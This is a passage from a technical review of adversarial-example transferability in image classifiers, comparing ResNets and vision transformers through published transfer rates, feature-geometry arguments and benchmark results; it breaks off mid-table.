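To show that such patterns carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image until a standard network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, and labelled it as that class. To a person, the whole training set looked mislabelled. A new network trained on this set reached 63.3% accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images when the wrong classes were random. When each class was always relabelled as the same wrong class, so that a network relying on the visible content would answer wrongly, accuracy was still 43.7%. The perturbations must have contained patterns that help to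 classify real images.

They then tested the link to transfer by training five architectures on a dataset of this kind made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned more from it were also more vulnerable to attacks transferred from a ResNet-50. This result fits the idea that transfer depends on shared patterns, although five architectures are a small sample.

Two models can also be vulnerable without relying on the same patterns. Tramèr and colleagues altered images of 3s and 7s so that two central pixels had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. A quadratic model can use this rule to tell the digits apart, but a linear one cannot. On the original images, attacks had transferred between the two models more than 60% of the time. On the altered images, each model was still easy to fool, but neither model's attacks fooled the other.

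The shared patterns also don't have to be fragile. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that examples computed on robust classifiers transfer better than examples computed on standard ones. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports the same for adversarially trained source models, which relied more on meaningful parts of the image and less on local texture. Transfer seems to depend more on whether two networks use the same patterns than on whether those patterns are robust. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) similarly concludes that transfer depends on the relation between source and target, not on the attack or the target alone. A shared network backbone mattered more for one attack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered more for a variant of Carlini-Wagner.

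On this account, a transferred attack that succeeds has presumably added evidence that both networks use to identify a wrong class, so the target's activations should move toward those of genuine images of that class. A white-box attack can use the same evidence, but it can also exploit quirks of the target alone. Such quirks exist, as shown by Preetum Nakkiran's work, cited by Ilyas and colleagues, which built adversarial examples that do not transfer and from which no network could learn a good classifier. Inside the target, successful transferred images might therefore look more like genuine images of the wrong class than white-box images do.

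Output labels give this idea some support. Liu and colleagues found that when images computed on VGG-16 fooled two networks, both networks gave the same wrong label in 12% to 40% of cases, even though there were 999 wrong labels to choose from. Some agreement would occur anyway, because networks tend to confuse similar classes. We also can't tell from the labels how unusual the underlying activations are.

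### Shared geometry inside the network

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) look for the cause of transfer in the activations. A network can represent more concepts than a layer has dimensions by giving them directions that are not perpendicular, which is known as superposition. The concepts then interfere with each other, so activating one partly activates others. Natural images rarely contain combinations of concepts for which this interference does much harm, but an attacker can construct them.

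Their simplest network has two linear layers. An input carries evidence for $k$ classes, the first layer $W_e$ compresses it into $m < k$ numbers, and the second layer reads out a score for each class. If $w_j$ and $w_t$ are the readout directions for the correct class and the wrong one, the most effective perturbation of a given $L_2$ length is

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_t - w_j)$$

The attack therefore changes every input in proportion to the overlap between that input's direction and the direction from one class to the other, even if the input has nothing to do with either class. PGD's perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with those predicted by this formula. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attack attempts failed.

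Stevinson and colleagues then varied how strongly the inputs were correlated during training, because correlations limit how a network can arrange its concepts. For each condition they compared 45 pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting point:

| Correlation between inputs | Arrangement across networks | Transfer success |
|---|---|---|
| Every class linked in one cycle | nearly identical | 98% |
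| Classes linked in pairs | partly alike | 33% |
| None | highly variable | 5% |

The networks in the bottom row had the same architecture and training distribution and were more than 95% accurate, yet attacks hardly transferred between them. Good performance on the same task is therefore not enough for attacks to transfer. In vision transformers, the arrangement of class directions was consistent across training runs and matched the structure of successful attacks, most closely when the researchers inserted a narrow layer before the classifier. The three transfer rates, however, come from the toy networks, and Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

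Similar geometry does not mean identical activations. If one network's features are a rotated copy of the other's, and its readout directions rotate in the same way, all the overlaps stay the same and so does the best attack. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, make the same point with a more general construction. Take a network that computes $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$ and build a second one from it with any invertible matrix $Q$:

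$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^\top w, \qquad \tilde w \cdot \tilde\phi(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

The two networks give the same output for every image, so an attack on the image transfers perfectly. Suppose the attacker instead adds a vector $r$ directly to the activations. The output changes by $w \cdot r$ in the first network and by $w \cdot Qr$ in the second. If $Q$ is a random rotation of $H$ dimensions and $r$ is the best attack on the first network, the second network's output is as likely to move in the opposite direction as in the intended one. The average size of that change, relative to the change in the first network, is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$, or 1.8% for 2,048 features.

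Gupta and colleagues tested this with ten ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds. They computed single perturbations, each meant to make a network classify 20 images of one class as another. Perturbations added to the pixels worked about as well on the other networks as on the source, or slightly less well. Those added to a hidden layer succeeded much less often on the other networks, though they occasionally did better at the first layer. In language models, perturbations of the internal input vectors mostly failed to transfer between independently developed models, whose activations had cosine similarities below 0.05. They did transfer between fine-tuned versions of one model, whose geometry was closer, with similarities above 0.9.

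The attacks compared here all act on pixels, so these failures do not predict that transferred images will fail. The pair of equivalent networks does show that the same image can cause the same error in both networks with very different feature displacements. Their outputs are identical, so their input gradients are too, and an attack takes the same steps on both. The white-box and transferred images are therefore identical, and no detector could separate them. However, if an attack displaces the first network's features by $\Delta\phi$, it displaces the second's by $Q^{-1}\Delta\phi$, which can be much longer or shorter when $Q$ stretches some directions.

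### Does less loss mean less displacement?

The first-order formulas invite an argument that transferred attacks should move the target's features less:

1. Within a given budget, no perturbation raises the target's loss more than the white-box one.
2. The source's gradient signs differ from the target's at pixels that matter to the target.
3. A transferred attack therefore raises the target's loss less.
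4. A smaller rise in loss means a smaller feature displacement.
5. Transferred attacks therefore displace the target's features less.

The white-box attack is guaranteed to be the best only while the loss is roughly linear. Over larger distances, an attacker who follows the target's own gradient can get stuck, and Demontis and colleagues point out that attacking a smoother source may then reach a better optimum of the target's loss. In one exception, transferred FGSM fooled Goodfellow and colleagues' network trained on attacked images slightly more often than white-box FGSM did. But the inequality usually holds, and separately trained networks almost always disagree on some pixels. The first three steps are therefore reasonable for small budgets, although the gap could be negligible for two networks as similar as the best-matched pairs in Stevinson and colleagues' experiment.

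The move from loss to displacement is where the argument breaks. Let $h$ be the gradient of the target's loss with respect to its features. A small feature displacement $\Delta\phi$ changes the loss by about $h \cdot \Delta\phi$, so

$$\|\Delta\phi\|_2 \ge \frac{\Delta L}{\|h\|_2}$$

A given rise in loss requires a displacement of at least this length, but the features can also move perpendicular to $h$ without changing the loss. A transferred attack raises the loss less, which lowers the minimum displacement but doesn't set a maximum. Real networks have ample room for such movement. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 pooled features and 1,000 class scores, and only the differences between scores affect the class probabilities. At least 1,049 independent directions in its pooled features therefore have no effect on the probabilities.

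A target with four pixels and two features is enough to show the problem:

$$z_1 = (1,1,1,1)\cdot x, \qquad z_2 = (3,3,3,-3)\cdot x$$

Suppose only $z_1$ decides the class and the attacker wants to raise it. The white-box step is $\epsilon(1,1,1,1)$. A source network whose gradient has a negative sign at the last pixel gives the step $\epsilon(1,1,1,-1)$.

| Step | Change in $z_1$ | Change in $z_2$ | Length of displacement |
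|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | $4\epsilon$ | $6\epsilon$ | $7.2\epsilon$ |
| Transferred | $2\epsilon$ | $12\epsilon$ | $12.2\epsilon$ |

The transferred step moves the deciding feature half as far as the white-box step does, but it moves the whole feature vector 1.7 times as far. Both steps have the same $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ length in pixels, so perturbation size cannot explain these differences. A detector that measured how far the feature vector moved would pick up the weaker, transferred attack more easily.

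The source need not be very different from the target. Its gradient could be $(1,1,1,-0.01)$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the target's gradient of $(1,1,1,1)$. Because an $L_\infty$ attack uses only the gradient's signs, the last pixel still moves by the full $\epsilon$, although the source barely responds to it. This may be common with robust sources. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that robust classifiers' gradients are much more concentrated around zero than non-robust classifiers' gradients, which suggests that many pixels hardly affect robust classifiers' decisions. A sign step computed from such a source still changes all those pixels, and another network may respond to them.

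The example refutes the inference but does not show that transferred attacks usually move features further. If the weights of $z_2$ were $(3,3,3,3)$, the white-box attack would move the features further, by $12.6\epsilon$ compared with $6.3\epsilon$ for the transferred attack. Which attack moves them further depends on how the target's other features respond to the pixels where the two gradients disagree.

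There is also a reason to expect white-box attacks to move features further on average. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the target's features with respect to the pixels, so that a small perturbation $\delta$ shifts the features by about $J\delta$. By the chain rule, the target's gradient is $g_B = J^\top h$. An $L_2$ step along this gradient contains no pixel changes that the layer ignores, and it favours changes that the layer amplifies. A transferred step includes changes chosen for another network, which may be little better than noise for the target. If they were pure noise, transferred displacements would typically fall between those of random noise and those of a white-box attack. But when the source was trained on similar photographs, its gradient may activate patterns that the target also computes but does not use for the class in question, as with $z_2$ in the example.

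Tramèr and colleagues provide a partial test, using a perturbation that was not computed from any network's gradient. They shifted images of 3s and 7s along the line between the two class averages in pixel space. They then split the resulting change in features into two parts, one along the line between the class averages in feature space and one perpendicular to it. For linear, quadratic and fully connected models, the balance between the two parts met the condition of a theorem that guarantees some errors. For a convolutional network, the balance did not meet that condition, but the network still misclassified 24% of the shifted images. In that network, at least, the class direction in pixel space did not correspond closely to the class direction in feature space.

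White-box experiments also distinguish how often an attack succeeds from how far it moves the features. *FDA* (Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu, 2019) compared three versions of PGD with an attack designed to disrupt the activations at every layer. It measured the cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity) between the clean and attacked features that enter the final layer of a ResNet-152, with all attacks at an $L_\infty$ budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. The success rates below come from a separate test in the same paper at a budget of 4, and give the share of images whose predicted label changed.

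| White-box attack on ResNet-152 | Label changed | Cosine distance of features |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss | 99.6% | 0.37 |
| PGD away from the predicted class | 99.5% | 0.49 |
| Feature disruption | 97.7% | 0.81 |
| PGD toward the least likely class | 88.2% | 0.60 |

The attack that changed the most labels had the smallest effect on the direction of the features. Small differences mean little because the two columns come from different budgets. The differences were also smaller in a second network, Inception-V3, where the distances ranged from 0.41 to 0.55. Even so, an attack's success rate is a poor guide to its effect on features.

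The attacker's objective can matter more than access to the target. Ganeshan and colleagues attacked an image-captioning system built on a version of Inception-V3 that had been trained for two million further steps. They computed the attacks first on the original Inception-V3, to test transfer, and then on the captioning system itself, as a white-box test. Without an attack, the captions scored 103 in the transfer test and 95 in the white-box test on a standard measure of agreement with human captions. PGD away from the predicted class lowered these scores to 48 and 32, and feature disruption lowered them to 4.9 and 4.1. White-box access therefore made a clear difference to PGD but almost none to feature disruption. However, the source and target models were closely related, and the caption score measures damage to the output, not how far the internal features moved.

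### Attacks that stop at the boundary

The argument also assumes that a white-box attacker uses the whole budget. A minimum-size attack, such as Carlini-Wagner at $\kappa = 0$, stops just past the decision boundary, so it may displace the features least of all, even with full access to the target. Yun and colleagues report lower amplification for Carlini-Wagner than for PGD, which is consistent with this, though failed attacks may explain part of the gap.

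A transferred attack usually cannot stop just past the source's boundary. For two fully connected networks trained on MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues found that the source's boundary lay at an average $L_2$ distance of 1.64 in the adversarial direction, and that the target's boundary was on average 0.32 away from the source's. An image that only just fools the source will therefore fail wherever the target's boundary is further out. For this reason, Demontis and colleagues chose attacks that maximise confidence within a perturbation budget. On ImageNet, the perturbations that Liu and colleagues transferred successfully were more than ten times the size of the small ones that worked on the source. At the usual settings, transferred images could therefore move features further simply because their perturbations are larger.

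The four-pixel example shows how much the stopping rule can change the result. Suppose the class flips once $z_1$ has risen by $m$. The white-box attack gets there with $\epsilon = m/4$ and the transferred attack with $\epsilon = m/2$. The lengths of the displacements are then:

| Weights of $z_2$ | Equal budget: white-box / transferred | Both just cross the boundary: white-box / transferred |
|---|---|---|
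| $(3,3,3,-3)$ | $7.2\epsilon$ / $12.2\epsilon$ | $1.8m$ / $6.1m$ |
| $(3,3,3,3)$ | $12.6\epsilon$ / $6.3\epsilon$ | $3.2m$ / $3.2m$ |

In the first target, the transferred attack moves the features 1.7 times as far as the white-box attack at equal budgets, and 3.4 times as far when both attacks stop at the boundary. In the second, the white-box attack moves the features twice as far at equal budgets, but the difference disappears when both stop at the boundary.

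## How well attacks transfer between ResNets and vision transformers

In 2021, three groups measured how often an attack computed on a ResNet or other convolutional network fools a vision transformer, and vice versa. One found almost no transfer in either direction. The other two found a fair amount, mostly from transformers to convolutional networks. The three groups' largest perturbation budgets differed by a factor of about 25, which explains most of the disagreement. Attacks have improved a great deal since then. With a large budget, a perturbation computed on a single ResNet-50 can now fool a standard vision transformer about nine times in ten, but most attacks still do much worse.

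### The 2021 measurements

Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, let each pixel change by only 1/255 of the brightness range, which is one grey level in an 8-bit image. They paired four vision transformers with four ResNets. Each pair came in three versions: trained on ImageNet alone (1.3 million images), or trained first on the larger ImageNet-21k (12.8 million) or JFT-300M (300 million). The attacks were FGSM and eight-step PGD, on 1,000 images. These are the PGD results for ViT-B/16, the base transformer with 16-pixel patches, and a 101-layer ResNet:

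| Training data | ViT accuracy: clean / own attack / ResNet's attack | ResNet accuracy: clean / own attack / ViT's attack |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 77.8% / 14.3% / 77.4% | 77.4% / 2.0% / 75.5% |
| ImageNet-21k first | 83.4% / 10.3% / 82.9% | 82.1% / 10.5% / 81.0% |
| JFT-300M first | 85.6% / 5.4% / 85.2% | 82.2% / 8.1% / 79.7% |

White-box attacks removed most of each model's accuracy, while transferred attacks barely reduced it. Over all 12 pairs, transferred PGD lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4 percentage points for the ResNets and 0.5 for the transformers. The ResNet lost more than the transformer in every pair, although a difference this small amounts to only a few images.

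Bhojanapalli and colleagues concluded that perturbations do not transfer between ResNets and vision transformers. But they did not test transfer between two ResNets or between two transformers, so they had no control for architecture. Their perturbations of one grey level may also have been too small to transfer between any two models. Liu and colleagues had already found that perturbations about this small transferred poorly even between convolutional networks.

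Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, supplied that control and used a much larger budget, about 16/255 on ImageNet. For each pair of models they took 1,000 images that both classified correctly. They ran FGSM, PGD and a version of iterated FGSM with momentum, and reported whichever transferred best:

| Source | ViT-B/16 fooled | ViT-L/16 fooled | ResNet-50 fooled | ResNet-152 fooled |
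|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | – | 89.1% | 44.0% | 40.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | 90.9% | – | 43.7% | 40.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.8% | 18.8% | – | 86.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.9% | 22.1% | 89.4% | – |

Here the architecture gap is unmistakable. Nearly nine in ten images transferred within a family, and between a fifth and a little under half transferred across. Attacks computed on transformers fooled ResNets roughly twice as often as the reverse. (One passage in the paper swaps the table's rows and columns, which would reverse this asymmetry, but the caption and the worked example support the reading given here.)

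The direction of the asymmetry depends on the dataset. Mahmood and colleagues repeated the experiment with a perturbation budget of about 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. On CIFAR-10, attacks from pure vision transformers fooled ResNets 13% to 20% of the time, while attacks from ResNets fooled the transformers 5% to 9% of the time. On CIFAR-100, attacks from ResNets transferred better, at 15% to 25% against 8% to 15%. The architectures, attacks and budget were the same on both datasets, so none of them can explain the reversal.

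*On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) used the largest budgets, up to 0.1 of the brightness range (about 25/255), and tested only FGSM. Adversarial images made on convolutional networks seldom fooled vision transformers, while those made on transformers fooled other models more often. At large budgets, images made on transformers could fool convolutional networks more often than images made on other convolutional networks.

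Their rates are error rates on all the attacked images, including those the target misclassified before the attack. ResNet-18 misclassified 30% of clean images and ViT-L/16 misclassified 21%, so some of the difference between targets would appear without an attack. Comparisons between two sources on the same target, such as the result at large budgets, do not have this problem.

On ImageNet, all three studies found that adversarial images made on transformers transfer better than those made on ResNets. They differ mainly in how much transfer they found, and the perturbation budget explains this better than the choice of attack. All three used FGSM, and in Bhojanapalli and colleagues' cross-architecture tests, FGSM with a budget of one grey level lowered no model's accuracy by more than 2.7 points, so switching from PGD to FGSM does not produce much transfer. Shao and colleagues, who varied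 the budget while keeping the models and the attack fixed, also suggested that transferable perturbations need a larger budget.

### Stronger attacks from a ResNet-50

The low transfer rates from ResNets to transformers came from simple attacks. An iterated attack that follows one network's gradient tends to exploit details specific to that network, much as a model can overfit its training data. Most later improvements to these attacks are designed to prevent this overfitting.

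In *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 source model so that it still worked well when its weights changed slightly. They then looked for perturbations of up to 8/255 that raised the average loss over many copies of the model with slightly different weights.

| Target | Iterated FGSM | Li and colleagues' method |
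|---|---|---|
| Ten convolutional networks (average) | 27.7% | 91.3% |
| ViT-B | 4.7% | 21.7% |
| Swin-B | 5.2% | 21.8% |
| BEiT | 3.6% | 29.8% |
| DeiT-B | 5.9% | 43.5% |

The bottom four rows are transformers. The new method fooled them four to eight times as often as iterated FGSM did, but the gap in percentage points between them and the convolutional networks grew. In 2023, an attack made on ResNet-50 could fool nearly any ordinary convolutional network but still fail on ViT-B almost 80% of the time.

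A benchmark from February 2026 shows how far other methods have closed that gap. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and compared them in one setting, with a budget of 16/255, ten steps for most iterative attacks, and 1,000 ImageNet-style images. The rates below are for attacks computed on a ResNet-50, or on a retrained version of one in the case of DRA:

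| Attack | Main idea | ViT | Swin | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | take one gradient step | 11.9% | 19.4% | 54.6% |
| Iterated FGSM | take many small steps | 7.5% | 15.7% | 36.5% |
| MI-FGSM | carry momentum over from earlier steps | 14.5% | 28.1% | 57.9% |
| BFA | disrupt features that other models probably share | 52.7% | 82.3% | 94.1% |
| MEF | find a region where the loss stays high for nearby images | 68.4% | 88.3% | 95.3% |
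| DRA | retrain the source so that its gradients follow the distribution of the data | 75.3% | 86.4% | 96.8% |
| OPS | combine many transformations with random perturbations | 90.6% | 96.3% | 98.8% |

Iterated FGSM fooled the source ResNet-50 99.6% of the time and FGSM only 49.2%, yet FGSM transferred better to every target in the table. The methods that transfer best are all somewhat less precise on the source model, but their perturbations still work when the image, the weights or the position in pixel space changes a little.

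Wang and colleagues found that several recent attacks, which their inventors had compared with weak baselines, did worse than older attacks from the same category. Attacks that run for the same number of steps can also use different amounts of computation, since some average many gradients within each step.

The success formula in this benchmark counts every misclassified image, including those the target got wrong before the attack. An adversarially trained target, one trained on attacked images, had an error rate of 39.7% under iterated FGSM and 40.6% under MI-FGSM. Because the rate is so high and changes so little between attacks, most of these errors are probably mistakes the model also makes on unattacked images. The standard ViT's error rate on the unattacked images can't have been much above 7.5%, so including those errors matters for the weakest attacks and hardly at all for OPS.

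### Which rates are comparable

The perturbation budget doubled between the 21.7% and 90.6% results against ViT, so the rise from 4.7% to 90.6% may partly reflect the larger budget. Iterated FGSM, the plain attack, fooled ViT-B 4.7% of the time at 8/255 in Li and colleagues' test and the benchmark's ViT 7.5% of the time at 16/255. A larger budget alone did little for it, so most of the rise to 90.6% probably comes from better methods. The inference is loose, because a good attack may gain more from a larger budget than a poor one, and the two tests used different numbers of steps.

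Transfer rates can differ between studies even when the perturbation budget is the same. At about 16/255, Mahmood and colleagues' ResNet-50 attacks fooled ViT-B/16 23.8% of the time, while the rate for MI-FGSM in Wang and colleagues' benchmark was 14.5%. The first figure is the best of three attacks, but one of the three was also MI-FGSM, and another, PGD, is close to iterated FGSM. Different trained versions of the models, attack settings and images can apparently shift a rate by several points.

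*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, March 2026) raises a more serious problem of comparison. Its attack compresses the image with an autoencoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion, adjusts the compressed version rather than the pixels, and decodes the result back into an image. It also averages over random resizing and cropping. When computed on a ResNet-50, the attack fooled ViT-B/16 71.3% of the time, compared with 49.5% for BFA, the best of the seven rival attacks tested. The baselines are reliable, because all seven rivals also appear in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, where their rates on ViT are within 4.3 percentage points of those in *Latent Transfer Attack*.

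The stated budget is 16/255, but the attack only penalises pixel changes beyond that limit and does not forbid them. The reported image quality shows that it exceeded the limit. Peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, expresses the root-mean-square pixel change on a logarithmic scale:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{255}{\text{RMS change}}$$

If no pixel may change by more than 16 levels, the RMS change can't exceed 16 and the PSNR can't fall below 24.05 decibels. Shaar and colleagues report an average PSNR of 22.26, which corresponds to an RMS change of nearly 20 levels. The autoencoder causes much of this. Encoding and decoding an image without any attack gives a PSNR of 25.98, an RMS change of about 13 levels, and an average error rate of 10.2% across the targets. The 71.3% therefore can't be ranked against the 68.4% for MEF or the 90.6% for OPS, which stayed within a hard limit.

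### From transformers to ResNets

Wang and colleagues also tested ten attacks designed for vision transformers and computed on ViT. These fooled ResNet-50 between 24.6% and 76.8% of the time, with a median of about 50%. The benchmark has 17 attacks of the same general type computed on ResNet-50, which alter the source model or how gradients flow through it. They fooled ViT between 14.2% and 75.3% of the time, with a median of 26%.

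The direction of transfer now seems to matter less than the method. The typical rates still differ by a factor of about two, as they did in 2021, but the attacks tested in each direction are different, and a few use specially trained source models. The highest single rate was also in the direction with the lower typical rates. OPS images made on ResNet-50 fooled ViT more often than images made on ViT by any of the ten attacks fooled ResNet-50.

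Model family is a poor predictor of transfer in other cases too. All ten ViT attacks fooled VGG-16, a convolutional network, more often than PiT, another transformer. One of the stronger attacks fooled VGG-16 79.7% of the time and PiT 68.3% of the time. VGG-16 may just be easy to fool, and its rate also includes any images it misclassifies without an attack.

### Why the architectures differ

One proposed cause is spatial frequency. Low-frequency perturbations vary slowly across an image, while high-frequency ones change from one pixel to the next. Shao and colleagues computed white-box PGD perturbations, kept only the low or only the high frequencies, and added the result back to the image. At a budget of 0.01, or about 2.5/255, the models scored as follows:

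| Model | Clean | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only | Whole perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 variant | 77.6% | 59.0% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7% | 55.8% | 33.4% | 0.9% |
| ViT-B/16 fed by ResNet layers | 84.0% | 79.0% | 7.3% | 0.1% |

The low frequencies hurt the ResNet and the plain transformer about equally, but the high frequencies hurt the ResNet much more. If perturbations made on a ResNet rely on fine patterns that have little effect on transformers, they should transfer badly to them. Shao and colleagues add that fine patterns tend to be specific to one model. An attack on a transformer has to rely on them less, which would explain why it transfers better.

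The bottom row helps separate the effect of architecture from that of data, because both transformers were pretrained on the same dataset. Putting ResNet layers in front made the model far more sensitive to high frequencies. However, this comparison measures sensitivity to a model's own attack, not transfer. The high band also contains 36 times as many frequency components as the low band, so its filter may have kept much more of the perturbation.

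Blurring the gradient is not enough to make a ResNet's perturbations transfer well to transformers, which suggests that frequency is not the main obstacle. Wang and colleagues' benchmark tests this almost directly by comparing MI-FGSM with TIM, which adds a step that blurs the gradient to smooth the perturbation. Adding this step raised the success rate on ViT only from 14.5% to 15.3%, and lowered it from 28.1% to 19.0% on Swin and from 22.5% to 16.5% on PiT.

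Shaar and colleagues attribute their attack's success on transformers to its concentration on low frequencies. Spectra of 100 perturbations confirm that concentration but don't show that it causes the transfer. Adding a smoothing step to the basic version of the attack lowered average success across the targets from 96.8% to 82.0%. But smoothing also shrank the perturbations, from an RMS change of about 26 levels to 18, so the drop doesn't refute the frequency explanation.

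The grid of patches in a vision transformer offers a different explanation. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that perturbations computed on transformers visibly lined up with the patch boundaries, while those computed on ResNets were less spatially coherent. A perturbation that fits the grid might lose its effect on a convolutional network, which has no such grid.

Some of Mahmood and colleagues' results fit this idea. They tested two versions of ViT-L/16, one for images 224 pixels wide and one for 512. Both use 16-pixel patches, so a patch in the larger image covers a smaller part of the scene. Attacks computed on the 224-pixel version fooled the 512-pixel version 64.5% of the time. Attacks in the other direction worked only 43.4% of the time, about as often as attacks from ViT-L/16 on ResNet-50. At equal image size, attacks computed on either ViT-B/16 or ViT-L/16 fooled the other about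 90% of the time. But resizing an image also blurs or distorts its perturbation, which could lower transfer between models of any kind.

The contrast between global attention and local convolution is harder to test. Wang and colleagues' benchmark includes transformers that fall between the two, such as Swin, which restricts attention to local windows, and Visformer, which mixes in convolutions. In every row of the table of ResNet-50 attacks above, both Swin and Visformer were easier to fool than the standard ViT. That fits an explanation based on local processing, but in Li and colleagues' experiment, Swin-B and ViT-B were equally hard to fool.

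Transformers may also depend less on long-range attention than their design suggests. When Bhojanapalli and colleagues allowed patches in a trained transformer to attend only to nearby patches, accuracy declined gradually. They measured this on clean images, so it's only weak evidence about how transformers behave under attack.

### Architecture or training?

ResNets and vision transformers often differ in training data as well as architecture, and a fair test would hold one fixed while changing the other. Bhojanapalli and colleagues come close, since the two models in each pair had the same pretraining data. Transfer stayed near zero with all three datasets, so matching the data did not make the models vulnerable to each other's attacks. The ResNets lost slightly more accuracy each time. With perturbations of only one grey level, however, transfer was so low that even a real effect of the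 data might not have shown.

Mahmood and colleagues tested transfer at a larger budget. Attacks made on a 50-layer BiT fooled ViT-B/16 9.8% of the time, compared with 23.8% for attacks made on ResNet-50. BiT models are ResNets pretrained on a much larger dataset before fine-tuning, as the vision transformers were, so this result is evidence against the idea that shared pretraining helps attacks transfer.

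Adversarial examples made on the same BiT model fooled ResNet-50 only 24.7% of the time. That is about as little transfer as between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, even though BiT and ResNet-50 are both convolutional networks with similar layouts and differ in their training. In the other direction, examples made on ResNet-50 fooled BiT 55.3% of the time. BiT also differs from an ordinary ResNet in its normalisation layers, so pretraining may not be the only reason for the low transfer.

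A transformer's training also affects how often transferred attacks fool it. DeiT-B has nearly the same architecture as ViT-B but was trained differently, with heavier data augmentation. Li and colleagues' method fooled DeiT-B twice as often as ViT-B, 43.5% of the time against 21.7%. The same attack fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only 11.0% of the time, even though the source was also a ResNet-50. In this case, changing the target's training reduced transfer more than changing its architecture did.

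Architecture therefore has some effect on transfer beyond that of pretraining data, but a ResNet-to-transformer transfer rate does not isolate it. A cleaner experiment, which none of these studies fully ran, would train both architectures on the same images with the same augmentation, use several random seeds, and compare transfer within and between the two groups at several attack budgets.

### What else predicts transfer

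Transfer depends heavily on the source model. *Defense That Attacks* reported that adversarially training the source improves transfer, and DRA's 75.3% on ViT also depends on retraining the source.

In Shaar and colleagues' experiments, no single ranking of source models held for every attack. All seven rival attacks fooled ViT-B/16 more often when computed on ResNet-152 than on the shallower ResNet-50. BFA's success rate, for example, rose from 49.5% to 66.6%, but it was only 30.4% when computed on VGG-16. The latent attack, by contrast, worked best when computed on VGG-16, with a success rate of 93.7%.

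Attacking several source models also helps. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, a basic attack on four convolutional networks together fooled ViT 32.2% of the time, compared with 14.5% for MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 alone. An attacker can therefore improve transfer to a transformer using only convolutional networks.

Hybrid models fall between ResNets and vision transformers. On CIFAR-10, Mahmood and colleagues tested a network that combines a ResNet-50 with transformer layers. Attacks crafted on this hybrid fooled a 56-layer ResNet 26.7% of the time, about twice the rate for attacks crafted on ViT-B/16, and fooled ViT-B/16 itself 58.1% of the time. Shared components seem to help attacks transfer to both kinds of model, much as a shared backbone did for one of the attacks on deepfake detectors.

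### Success rates and internal features

All of these rates are based on the target model's final answer. Features can move a long way without changing that answer, so a low transfer rate does not imply that the features moved only slightly. A high rate also does not mean that a transferred attack moves features as a white-box attack would.

Transfer rates affect how researchers can measure feature displacement. Suppose they attack 1,000 images that ViT-B classifies correctly, using iterated FGSM at 8/255. The white-box attack would succeed on nearly all of them, and an attack computed on ResNet-50 would succeed on about 47. Averaging over all 1,000 images would mostly compare successful attacks with failed ones. Keeping only the images on which the transferred attack succeeded would leave about 47. Those images were probably close to a class boundary to begin with, so their features may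 have needed to move less than usual.

Stronger transfer attacks ease this problem. At OPS's rate, about 900 of the 1,000 transferred images would succeed. The white-box images would then have to come from the same attack, run directly on ViT-B, because some of these attacks, such as BFA, are designed to disrupt internal features, unlike plain PGD.

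## What has been measured inside the target model

Papers on transfer often draw conclusions about internal features without measuring any in the target model. Some measure features only in the source model, while others infer them from the labels the target assigns.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), which tests medical-imaging classifiers, relies on labels. Among its convolutional networks, transferred attacks fooled Inception-v3 81.2% to 82.4% of the time and ResNet-50 72.0% to 73.5%, depending on the source network. The paper concludes that convolutional networks learn features distinct enough to make transfer uneven. But if mismatched features were limiting transfer, the rate should depend on the pairing of source and target. Instead, it differs by about nine percentage points between these two targets and by less than two between sources, so ResNet-50 may simply be harder to fool.

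Two other papers from 2026 also don't measure features inside the target model. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* runs adversarial images made on ResNet-18s through ViT-B/16 and DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and compares the targets' accuracy. *One Attack to Fool Them All* examines features only in the source models. It measures how closely each layer's representation resembles the final layer's, and uses the result to choose which late layers to attack.

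### Attacks aimed at intermediate features

An ordinary attack works on the source's class scores, while a feature-level attack works on one of its hidden layers. In 2019, Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues, in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, introduced one called the Activation Attack. To make a dog pass for a plane, it perturbs the photograph of the dog until the source's activations at layer $L$ resemble those for a photograph of a plane:

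$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \big\|\phi_{A,L}(x_{\text{dog}}+\delta) - \phi_{A,L}(x_{\text{plane}})\big\|_2$$

The attack takes ten signed gradient steps with momentum. Inkawhich and colleagues compared it with a momentum attack on the class scores, using a budget of about 18/255 and ResNet-50 as the target:

| Source and dataset | Any error: score attack / Activation Attack | Intended class: score attack / Activation Attack |
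|---|---|---|
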